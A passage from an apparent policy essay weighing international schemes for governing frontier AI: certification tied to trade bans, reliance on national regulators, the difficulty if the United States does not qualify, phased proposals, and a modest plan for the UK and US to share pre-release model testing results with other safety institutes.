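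A country could also be required to write the trade bans into its own laws to keep its certificate. Sanctions usually fail because each government hopes that others will bear the cost. Under this requirement, each government would have to enforce the bans or risk being shut out itself. The organisation could also monitor companies for countries that lack testers, which would suit Kenya.

The design is meant to protect secrecy. American inspectors would deal with American companies, so no foreign official would need to see a model. International organisations for shipping and civil aviation already work through national authorities in roughly this way. The weakness is that other countries would rely on the home regulator's competence, as European regulators did with the Boeing 737 MAX.

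A bigger difficulty is that the United States would probably not qualify. It has no general legal duty to test frontier models before release, and its June 2026 order rules out a mandatory licence. The members would then have to ban products containing American AI, which could now include a large share of the world's software. The EU might be able to sustain such a ban, at great cost. Kenya, which is trying to attract American developers, would be very unlikely to try. A large group's threat to exclude an exporter works much better against a small one than against one whose products everyone wants.

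The plan would look much more promising if the US joined, because its chip exports would give other countries a reason to comply. Trager and colleagues suggest that a smaller group could begin and expand later. That seems sensible, but the nuclear case suggests the group would need to include the main supplier from the start.

Other proposals also build up in stages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines national regulation with an international agency, an agreement on chips and a US-led partnership of allies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, in which the US and China first promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on each other's power grids and hospitals, and later bring in other countries. Both plans depend on the US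 government wanting an international system, which the current administration does not.

A more modest mix could use the most successful part of the nuclear agreements. Britain and the US could keep testing unreleased models together, but promise to give the Network their methods, logs and non-dangerous findings within, say, 30 days of a model's public release. They could also set a date to decide which other institutes may join the early tests, and what those institutes must do to qualify. Developers would have to agree, and some findings would remain secret. But Kenya, Singapore and Canada would know what Britain and the US owe them and when, which they can't learn from any of the agreements published so far.
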